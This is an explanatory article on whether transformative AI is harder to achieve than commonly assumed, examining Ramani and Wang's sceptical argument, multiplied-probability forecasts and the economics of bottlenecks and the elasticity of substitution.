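# Is transformative AI much harder to achieve than commonly assumed? What automating invention would require

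## What "transformative AI" and "automating invention" mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term describes AI's effect, unlike "artificial general intelligence", which describes a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. AI systems have become very good at intellectual work, and many of the people who build them expect very fast economic growth to follow. A number of economists and some AI researchers think it will not follow for a long time. They argue that new technology comes out of a long series of steps, and that AI has to do nearly all of them before the whole series speeds up much. "Automating invention" means having machines carry out those steps, from the first question to a working product that people use.

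### Definitions of transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI risk. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. People tended to think the term meant a smaller change. In a later note, Open Philanthropy attributed this to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much more modest. The note charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions (roughly,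 electrification and computing). An AI as important as electricity would therefore not count as transformative under this definition.

Karnofsky thought this comparison left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size. He also counted AI that could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016, at roughly what people cost. AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons counted too if it drove an equally large change. The condition about scientists concerns what the AI is able to do alone, and people might still work alongside it and get further that way. Karnofsky said that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought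 an AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. In a later essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called the scientific version PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Read literally, that is a demanding standard, since scientists' work involves physical tasks and professional contacts as well as thinking.

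In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) defines AI as transformative for a given outcome if it makes progress on that outcome ten times as fast. The Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate to something like 10 to 20 times what it had been before 1700, and Jones used the lower end of that range. The outcome can be as narrow as survival with one heart condition or as broad as the productivity of a whole economy, so AI could be transformative for software without speeding up most of the economy. The dispute about difficulty is mainly about the economy as a whole, where transformative AI would mean growth roughly ten times as fast as today's.

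A machine can be far better than any human at important tasks and still fail that test. Economists rely heavily on regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others, and a regression on a large data set requires inverting a large matrix. Benjamin Jones reckons that inverting one by hand would take him his entire lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Computers have made this essential step millions of times faster, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate. The growth economist Charles Jones explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) adds that a desktop computer now gives its owner 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive.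 The matrix example shows that the size of a machine's advantage on some tasks is a poor guide to its overall effect, though it does not settle anything about AI, because a matrix inverter is very narrow and current AI is broad.

### Growth and total factor productivity

Economists usually measure living standards by output per person, the value of everything a country produces in a year divided by its population. In the United States, it has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The trend has never exceeded 3 percent in whichever country led the world economy at the time. Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang open their 2023 case for scepticism, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, in The Gradient, with this record.

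At 2 percent growth a year, output per person doubles in 35 years and grows nearly twentyfold in 150. At 20 percent, it would double in under four years, and the roughly twentyfold rise since the 1870s would take about sixteen. The reports that Karnofsky summarises define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year for the world economy. He thinks PASTA could bring growth of 100 percent or more, which would at least double the world economy every year.

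Since Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet have all arrived. Surprisingly, none of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate of 2 percent. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published Charles Jones's essay, suggests in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), on his blog Conversable Economist, that it may have taken all of these inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, AI might be the next invention that keeps growth at that rate.

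Output per person can rise because each worker has more equipment, or because the same workers produce more with the same equipment. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, measures the second kind of gain. If a bakery makes 5 percent more bread with the same bakers and ovens because someone found a better way to schedule the baking, its total factor productivity has risen by 5 percent. This is economists' usual measure of technical progress, but they calculate it as the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Better management and new technology both raise it, and bad regulation can lower it.

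Benjamin Jones puts long-run growth in living standards at 1.8 percent a year, so a tenfold acceleration would mean 18 percent. He also considers a much milder case, in which AI raises the rate to 2.6 percent, and finds that living standards would still multiply about fifty times over the next 150 years. So one can think that AI will not be transformative in the tenfold sense and still expect it to matter enormously.

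### The idea production function

Most modern theories of growth centre on ideas, because ideas don't get used up. To double a factory's output, its owners need twice the machines and materials, but they can reuse the same design. Everyone can use an idea at the same time, and Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes this property as the fundamental explanation for exponential growth. To raise growth permanently rather than temporarily, AI most likely has to raise the rate at which people and machines come up with useful ideas.

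An idea production function is a formula for that rate. A common version, written for the growth rate of ideas, is

Ȧ / A = δ × H × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge and Ȧ is the amount added each year, so Ȧ / A is the percentage growth of knowledge. H is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as knowledge accumulates, which economists call diminishing returns to research. Paul Romer's 1990 model in effect set β to zero, so twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate. But the number of researchers in the United States rose a great deal and growth did not, and in 1995 Charles Jones proposed a version with β above zero. Once knowledge has doubled, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes twice as many researchers if β is 1 and eight times as many if β is 3.

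The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is a study by four economists, Charles Jones among them. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate in various industries, products and firms by the research effort behind it. Computer chips are their clearest example. Chip density kept doubling on schedule for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while the growth each researcher yields has fallen by a factor of 41. (The second number is larger because growth itself slowed over the period.)

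How bad this looks depends partly on how progress is measured. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. In percentage terms, however, growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 percent a year, because yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150. Bloom and colleagues use percentages, which is the right choice for studying economic growth because it is itself a percentage. But by that measure, ideas can become "harder to find" even if researchers are discovering as much as they used to.

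A more serious challenge is that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from productivity rather than observing them directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents instead, using census records on all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They found the decline reported in older work only in the raw patent counts of publicly traded firms. A firm's patents also predict its productivity growth at least as well as they did four decades ago. The decline was in the growth that patents don't account for. As Fort and colleagues concede, patents cover only some ideas. The ideas that matter most for growth may be among those that nobody patents.

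The two accounts imply different difficulties for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, AI must supply more and more research effort just to hold growth steady, and still more to accelerate it. With β at 1, a one-off tenfold increase in research effort multiplies the growth rate by ten at first, but only by five once knowledge has doubled. If Fort and colleagues are right, the supply of ideas is adequate and something else is holding growth down. They mention regulation, market structure and a weaker spread of ideas between firms as possible factors. These would presumably also limit the growth from AI's ideas.

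The formula also shows why AI excites growth theorists. H has always meant people, whose numbers grow slowly. If software could do everything a researcher does, H could grow as fast as companies can build computers. But if software can do only part of the job, it is unclear what value H should have. Benjamin Jones replaces H with a set of separate research tasks, each done by a person or a machine, so the result depends on what those tasks are.

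### The steps of one invention

Developing a cancer drug is a good example because it takes many kinds of work. In the table, "thinking" means work that someone could do at a computer with existing information. "Physical" work involves handling matter or waiting for it to do something. "Social" steps depend on other people's agreement.

| Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Choose a cancer to work on and raise the money | Thinking, social |
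| Find a mutation that drives the cancer | Physical, thinking |
| Work out the structure and function of the protein involved | Thinking, physical |
| Learn how cells modify that protein, which changes how active it is | Mostly physical |
| Find a compound that disrupts the cancer's pathway, with few side effects | Thinking, physical |
| Test the compound in cells, then in animals | Physical |
| Test it in people | Physical, social |
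| Win a regulator's approval | Social, thinking |
| Manufacture the drug at scale | Physical |
| Persuade insurers or health services to pay and doctors to prescribe | Social |

The scientific steps, from the mutation to the human tests, follow Benjamin Jones's outline. The remaining steps are the usual ones for funding a drug and getting it to patients. No step can be done by thinking alone, and the physical ones require specialised equipment, such as electron microscopes that image frozen proteins and mass spectrometers that identify molecules by weight.

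AlphaFold, the AI system that won its makers a Nobel Prize, predicts the folded shape of a protein. That is a major advance on part of the third row, but Jones judges that it does not, by itself, speed up drug design as a whole very much, and the table suggests why. The steps also loop, since a compound that poisons mice sends the team back to the design stage. Better thinking can therefore save physical work by picking better candidates in the first place, though people in this debate disagree about how much.

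Other fields, such as pure mathematics and software design, are nearly all thinking, and Jones expects that extremely capable AI could multiply progress there enormously. But a field that looks like desk work can still have social steps. An economist who wants to use confidential US government data has to propose the project to the Census Bureau, wait for approval, get into a secure data centre, and go through a disclosure process before publishing.

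### The common assumption

By late 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. They have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Almost all of this work falls under "thinking" in the table.

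The common assumption is that AI able to do intellectual work at this level, or somewhat above it, will soon bring very fast economic growth. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), AI researchers and chief executives expect large effects within decades or even years, while economists' models predict small ones. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, once described the idea as a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does not take the second step for granted. He wrote in 2024 that people should ask which other factors become limiting once intelligence is very high.

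The assumption is at least as old as the term itself. One of Karnofsky's 2016 illustrations of transformative AI was a system that reads the scientific literature, generates new hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He presented this as a possibility, not a prediction. But his list includes only thinking tasks and leaves out the next step, running the experiments.

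## The case for great difficulty, premise by premise

Arjun Ramani was covering business and economics for The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang was an engineer at Google DeepMind, when they published their essay in The Gradient in June 2023. They made no claim to new arguments. They wanted to combine points that economists, computer scientists and historians had made separately, and they often linked to a source instead of repeating its reasoning. Mathers (2023), in *Interesting shallow round-up of reasons to be skeptical*, called the result "pretty shallow" when he shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, though he thought most of its lines of thought were worth working through. The essay does read a bit like a list, but underneath it are four premises and a conclusion:

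1. Growth will accelerate greatly only if AI improves every essential sector of the economy and every essential step of innovation.
2. Some of those sectors and steps resist AI for technical reasons.
3. Social barriers keep AI out of others, even where the technology works.
4. Smarter AI will not necessarily remove these obstacles.
5. Therefore all the hurdles have to fall together, and AI will more likely resemble earlier great inventions than outdo them.

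### The premises and what depends on them

Premise 1 comes from the theory of bottlenecks, in which the slowest essential step limits the speed of the whole process. Ramani and Wang imagine research with only two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if AI writes the summaries instantly, someone still has to do the pipetting before there are results for the next paper. Charles Jones made a similar point in 2026 about what he calls "weak links", but he expects them to slow an acceleration rather than prevent it.

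Ramani and Wang offer many candidates for premise 2. Robots could not tie shoelaces, AI systems had trouble learning what causes what, and much expert knowledge was missing from their training data because nobody had written it down. They also doubt that larger models would fix all this, since the money and text for training them might run out. They cite an estimate by OpenAI's economists that GPT-4 and the software built on it could affect at least half of the tasks in 19 percent of jobs, and infer that more than 80 percent of workers would see less than half of their tasks affected. That was a fair reading in 2023, but an estimate for GPT-4 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

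Premise 3 covers regulation, resistance to new technology, and work that people want humans to do. Education, for example, may be largely about motivating students.

In their fourth premise, Ramani and Wang respond to the objection they had heard most often, that AI will soon automate AI research and the resulting powerful intelligence will solve everything else. They argue that many of the same hurdles stand in the way of automating AI research, and that research and development would still need more than a highly intelligent machine.

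The argument needs only one of premises 2 and 3, because either the technical or the social hurdles would slow growth on their own. But it needs both premise 1 and premise 4. If premise 1 is false, very fast progress in a few fields might be enough, however badly the others lag. If premise 4 is false, overcoming one hurdle could remove the rest. The argument is hard to refute by pointing to new AI abilities, because each ability removes only one of many hurdles. Critics do better to challenge premise 1 or premise 4.

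Ramani and Wang do not rule out explosive growth, and they concede that growth has accelerated before and that AI might not need to clear every technical hurdle on their list. They say breakthroughs could come tomorrow or not for a very long time, so their claim that transformative AI is "really, really hard" to achieve comes with no date or probability. They cite an exchange between the researcher Tom Davidson and Benjamin Jones as probably the best case against their view. They also expect AI to matter as much as the internet or the steam engine did, which they call an exciting outcome.

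Ramani and Wang find the hurdles daunting as a group because they think solving all of them is "a combinatorially harder problem" than solving some. If AI has to clear ten hurdles and has an even chance at each, its chance of clearing all ten is about one in a thousand. This calculation assumes the hurdles are independent, and Ramani and Wang gave no numbers of their own.

### Multiplying the hurdles

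Two authors whom they cite did give numbers. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below what people cost. This is a very high bar. A superhuman AI that was expensive to run would not meet it, and neither would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities. They listed ten things that all have to go right by 2043 and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone right:

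| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
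| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Most of the individual figures look reasonable, even generous, but the result is tiny because ten of them are multiplied together. Even if AI labour were certain to cost less than $25 an hour, the total would rise only to 2.5 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought even 3 percent was unlikely and that getting above 10 percent would take unreasonably high probabilities.

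When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that multiplying probabilities works only for independent events. Cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production, for example, would tend to come together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps were "massively correlated" but said that they had allowed for this. Their 46 percent for chips and power is conditional on the previous steps succeeding, and they would have put it much lower otherwise. They are right mathematically, because the probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, whether or not they are correlated. But a forecaster still has to raise the later probabilities by enough, which is harder than it sounds.

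Suppose there are ten steps and each has a 60 percent chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.6 percent. Now suppose the steps share a cause, such as whether AI takes over most research, and that there is an even chance of this happening. If it happens, each step has a 90 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has 30 percent. Each step considered alone still has a 60 percent chance, but the chance of all ten is now

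½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17 percent

That is almost thirty times higher. To get this answer by multiplying conditional probabilities, a forecaster would have to assign 60 percent to the first step, 75 percent to the second, 84 percent to the third, and figures rising towards 90 percent to the later steps. The probabilities rise because each success is evidence that AI has taken over research. A forecaster who saw that the steps were related, but raised the later figures only to 65 percent, would get about 1 percent.

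Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures do not climb like this. If inventing the right algorithms made each of the next four steps 90 percent likely, their overall estimate would be 15 percent, even with all five derailment risks unchanged. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether early successes make later ones easy, though 15 percent isn't necessarily a better forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks early successes would have this effect. In his view, automating research and development would radically shorten the time to AGI, and it is among the most important considerations in forecasting it. He also considers the paper's definition of AGI relatively extreme and prefers to forecast AI's economic impact.

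Other routes to the same goal also raise the odds. A critic of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* pointed out that AI does not need to learn as quickly as a human if it can learn from many examples in parallel, which is already the dominant way of training it. The critic complained that the paper gave this route a chance of less than 10 percent without explaining why it might fail. If a step has a 40 percent chance of success, adding a second, independent route with the same odds would raise that chance to 64 percent. If all five technical steps had such a second route, their combined probability would rise from about 1 percent to about 9 percent.

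The estimate also depends on how finely the steps are divided. If a step with an 80 percent chance is split into four parts, each part needs a probability of almost 95 percent to keep the total the same. A cautious forecaster might give each part 85 percent, and the product would fall to 52 percent. Most people are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100 percent, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. This is known as the multiple stage fallacy, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised it as a risk of their method. Good forecasters still use the method often, because people who judge a story as a whole tend to forget how many things it requires.

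Critics also disputed the five derailments, arguing that if AI has already cleared the technical steps by 2043, a war could hardly have prevented that. The authors replied that the derailments would come earlier and delay those steps. The disagreement makes little difference to the total, since leaving out all five would only raise it from 0.4 to 1.1 percent.

"Combinatorially harder" is thus right for independent hurdles, but it could be off by a factor of ten or more for hurdles with a common cause. Ramani and Wang drew up their list more than three years ago, long enough to see which of the technical hurdles have been cleared and whether they were cleared together.

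### The technical hurdles of 2023 in late 2026

| Hurdle | The sceptics' view in 2023 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of scaling | Ten times more computing power is impractical | Fell |
| Text data | High-quality text may run out by 2026 | Shrank |
| Unreliability | Work that has to be reliable is safe from AI for some time | Shrank |
| Driverless cars | Developers have failed despite massive effort | Shrank |
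| Radiology | Demand for radiologists keeps growing | Stands |

In 2023, training a model with ten times more computing power seemed to require hundreds of billions of dollars in extra hardware. Ramani and Wang quoted SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calling this "not practical". Technology companies then spent the money. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects that year, much of it for AI. Ramani and Wang had also found it "telling" that OpenAI was not going to train GPT-5 for some time, but it released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has released several successors since.

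Researchers also found a way around part of the cost. Wang's *2024 letter* (2024) recounts that they had long known it would become prohibitively expensive to keep enlarging the initial training. They turned to having models compute for longer before answering, which greatly improved results in mathematics and programming.

The warning about text came from Villalobos and colleagues, who forecast in 2022 that high-quality language data might run out by 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to somewhere between 2026 and 2032. Wang himself, in the *2024 letter*, called reports of a data shortage greatly exaggerated. He expected companies to pay for simulated environments in which AI could learn to act, because the supply of data responds to demand like any other supply. Human writing is still limited, but models now learn a lot from problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no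 new human text. This works much less well where nobody can check the answer quickly.

Reliability is harder to score, because models can be excellent on average and still fail unpredictably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues estimated from the repeated answers how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants in a group four times. The top five averaged 86 percent.

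The gap between 97 and 86 percent is smaller than one might expect. If each answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster: a model gets most groups right every time and fails repeatedly on a few. This is the same arithmetic as for the ten steps, with correlation raising the chance that every answer is right.

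Kelly and colleagues also designed the test to find weaknesses. They kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so scores on ordinary easy questions would presumably be higher. Individual human raters got 91 percent of the original questions right, but nobody asked them to do it 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent. The type of mistake should worry an employer more. Visual perception, which a lot of work outside an office depends on, accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less there than with text.

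Long tasks are a separate test because an early mistake can ruin everything after it. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and expected that making them work would take a decade. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Software is a favourable case, however, because an agent can run its code and fix what breaks. A broader study by the research group MIT FutureTech, summarised in the blog post *Rising Tides*, found that near-perfect performance on most text-based tasks may still be years away. The group was also cautious about widespread automation in fields that cannot tolerate errors.

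Driverless cars are such a field, and the sceptics had a very good record on them. Ramani and Wang report that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reviewed 31 predictions about self-driving that industry insiders had made since 1960. All 27 that had come due were wrong. Driverless taxis did eventually arrive, and by early 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week. Its cars stay inside mapped areas of selected cities, which makes the problem considerably easier. They have also replaced few drivers so far, since Americans make several billion car trips a week and Waymo's share was only about one in ten thousand.

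Radiology has gone the other way. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Yet Ramani and Wang found that job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021. American radiology programmes offered a record number of training places in 2025, by which time the regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for the field. Ramani and Wang attribute the continued demand for radiologists to a "long tail" of cases that are missing from the training data, hard to describe or too risky to hand over to AI. Radiologists also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Job numbers are an imperfect test, because cheaper and faster readings can lead doctors to order more scans. But they show that AI can become very good at a profession's best-known task without shrinking the profession.

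The hurdles of cost, text and reliability were overcome together, largely because the same spending helped with all three, as did the discovery that models improve when they reason for longer. Multiplying separate odds for each hurdle in 2023 would therefore have given too pessimistic a forecast. Automating driving and radiology depended much more on things outside the models, including years of road testing, legal responsibility and the rest of a doctor's job. This is some evidence that the purely intellectual hurdles are correlated with one another, but weaker evidence that they are correlated with these outside hurdles.

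### What Ramani and Wang have written since

Wang changed his mind about much of premise 2. In the *2024 letter*, he argued that AI will pass every "evaluation" people can state, meaning a test with a clear score that researchers can compute quickly. His examples included unproven theorems and dexterous robots. He had once been unsure whether this would happen in his lifetime, but he now thought it almost surely would, and very soon.

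Wang also predicted that AI will fall short on every ability that people struggle to put into words. Researchers can describe in some detail how to run a study of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves as it grows, so he expected AI to do one from a single instruction before long. But they cannot describe the process that first led someone to apply scaling laws to AI. He saw the same difficulty with prices, which emerge only when people buy and sell, and with novels, which become classics only after readers have spent time with them. He called this difficulty a "Hayekian obstacle", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners lack information that does not exist until people act.

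AI's recent proofs of long-open conjectures fit the first prediction well. They hardly test the second, because proving a conjecture is about as precise a goal as there is. If Wang is right, the steps of invention most likely to be hard to automate are those where nobody can define success in advance, such as choosing a research question or guessing what customers will want.

He has since changed his view further. In *AI's Reluctant Believer*, Dialectic's notes from an interview about his 2025 letter, he says he used to think AGI would not happen in his lifetime and now thinks it will. But he still holds that automating a job's tasks does not automate the job, because the work shifts towards judgement and purpose.

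Ramani's experience since 2023 has drawn him towards premise 3. He moved to India that year to report on its economy and gained a much deeper appreciation of the social and institutional barriers that slow the adoption of technology, according to *About Arjun Ramani*, a profile by the fellowship programme PD Soros. He is now studying technological change for a doctorate in economics at MIT.

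## Bottlenecks: why output follows its slowest part

The argument that transformative AI is very hard to achieve starts from the premise that slow steps hold back fast ones. In The Gradient, Ramani and Wang illustrate this with an economy that makes only think-pieces and buildings. If AI made writing a hundred times faster but did nothing for construction, people would still want buildings, which think-pieces can't replace, and the economy might only double in size. Ramani and Wang note that the exact figure depends on how demand for the two products responds to prices and incomes, and economists sum up much of that response in a single number.

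### The elasticity of substitution

That number is the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It measures how readily people use more of one thing in place of another when relative prices change. If think-pieces become 10 percent cheaper relative to buildings, and people respond by buying about 5 percent more think-pieces per building, σ is 0.5. Think-pieces then take a smaller share of spending, because their price has fallen by more than purchases have risen. If σ were 1, the share would stay the same, and above 1 it would grow. Economists call things complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

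The same number can describe how tasks combine within a firm or a whole economy. Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have built a detailed model of this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a formula for total output that, for a list of separate tasks, is

Y = Z × [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. The weights α₁, α₂ and so on reflect how much each task matters. Z covers productivity gains that aren't specific to one task, such as better quality. Within a task, a machine can fully replace a person, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, however, σ is below 1, so more of one task is a poor replacement for another.

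At a σ of 0.5, the formula works the same way as the one for average speed. If someone who used to walk a whole route now flies half the distance, their average speed will at most double, however fast the plane is, because the walking half takes as long as before.

For the economy of think-pieces and buildings, suppose that each accounts for half of spending at first and that nobody changes jobs. The effect of a hundredfold gain in writing then depends on σ:

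| σ | Total output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 43 |

A σ of about 0.5 would produce Ramani and Wang's doubling. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses that value as an example of strong complementarity between technology and human skill, and 5 as an example of easy substitution. If redundant writers could retrain as builders, output would slightly more than triple at a σ of 0.5, still far less than a hundredfold increase.

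### Baumol, O-rings and weak links

Economists have several names for bottlenecks, with slightly different meanings. The Baumol effect concerns prices and spending. William Baumol and William Bowen observed in the 1960s that a Schubert string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it ever did. But musicians' pay has to keep up with everyone else's, or they would find other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Ramani and Wang cite a book by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok that explains modern prices this way. Televisions and food have become cheap, while healthcare and education take up a growing share of income and slow growth.

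In the two-product economy with a σ of 0.5, writing falls from half of all spending to 1 percent. Doubling its speed again would add only 0.5 percent to output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's insight to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory is named after the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986, as Conversable Economist recounts. In Kremer's model, a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together. If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance of going right, the product works only 35 percent of the time. Perfecting nine of them raises this to 90 percent. It also makes the tenth step more valuable, because perfecting that step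 now adds 10 percentage points instead of 4. Charles Jones gives a similar explanation for radiologists' higher pay. He thinks that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise the wage of the person who does the rest.

Jones and Tonetti call tasks with a σ below 1 "weak links". Even unlimited amounts of every other task can't make up for a shortage of one. Jones's examples include supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chipmakers depend on. Ramani and Wang cite work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson on the same problem in cars, where engine software and safety sensors can improve quickly while batteries lag behind. The three economists found in historical US data that such uneven innovation had slowed overall productivity growth.

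### Infinite productivity at some tasks

Jones and Tonetti use their formula to work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. They put the tasks that machines take over in group 1 and all the others in group 2. Leaving out Z, the formula becomes

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

In a competitive economy, each term's share of the total on the right equals the corresponding group's share of costs. If group 1's cost share is s, the group 2 term therefore equals (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ).

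Now let Y₁ go to infinity. The exponent is negative because σ is below 1, so the group 1 term shrinks to zero and only the group 2 term remains. If Y′ is the new level of output, then

Y′^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y^((σ−1)/σ)

Solving for the ratio of new output to old gives

Y′ / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. At a σ of 0.5 the outer exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, and that this work earns half of all labour income. Labour receives about two-thirds of output, so s is one third. At a σ of 0.3, which is their main assumption, output rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 19 percent. (The March 2026 draft prints 18, apparently a slip.)

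These gains are remarkably small, but they grow very quickly as σ approaches 1:

| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times |
| 0.95 | 1.5 times | about 2,200 times |

At a σ of exactly 1, infinite software alone would make output infinite. So the argument needs σ to be well below 1, and its value is fairly uncertain. In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and got a gain of 50 percent from cognitive work. A July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives Jones and Tonetti's value as 0.2, which would reduce the gain to 11 percent.

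Growth of 20 percent a year, roughly the pace that would count as transformative, would multiply output about sixfold in ten years. If that growth came only from machines becoming infinitely productive at the tasks they took over, those tasks would have to make up 84 percent of costs if σ is 0.5, and nearly 99 percent if it is 0.3. In a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones said that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links have equal cost shares, the formula shows output rising to 2.3 times its original level when σ is 0.3 and 6.7 times when it is 0.5, so the effect is modest only at the lower value.

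The formula also holds the amount of labour in other jobs fixed, although AI would free cognitive workers to move into them. If they all did, doubling the labour there, and were just as good at the work, output would rise by about 48 percent instead of 19 at a σ of 0.3. That is optimistic, since most lawyers, for example, would need time to become good electricians. Even so, the gain would happen only once, and spread over ten years it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth. The calculation leaves out any new ideas that AI produces, which Jones and Tonetti include in their simulations of the future.

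### Evidence that σ is low

Nobody has measured σ between all the tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues reviewed those studies in 2022 and favoured a figure of 0.3. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated 0.5 to 0.7 in 2021, and Alwyn Young found about 0.4 to 0.5 in 2025. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them for the tasks machines already do, and they also hand machines new tasks. The estimates reflect both responses, so σ between a fixed set of tasks should be lower.

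Computers provide separate evidence of bottlenecks. Desktop computing power has increased 100-million-fold since the early 1970s, but output per person has not quite tripled. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses would have shifted towards it enough to raise computers' share of income. In US private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent because computer prices have dropped faster than computer use has grown.

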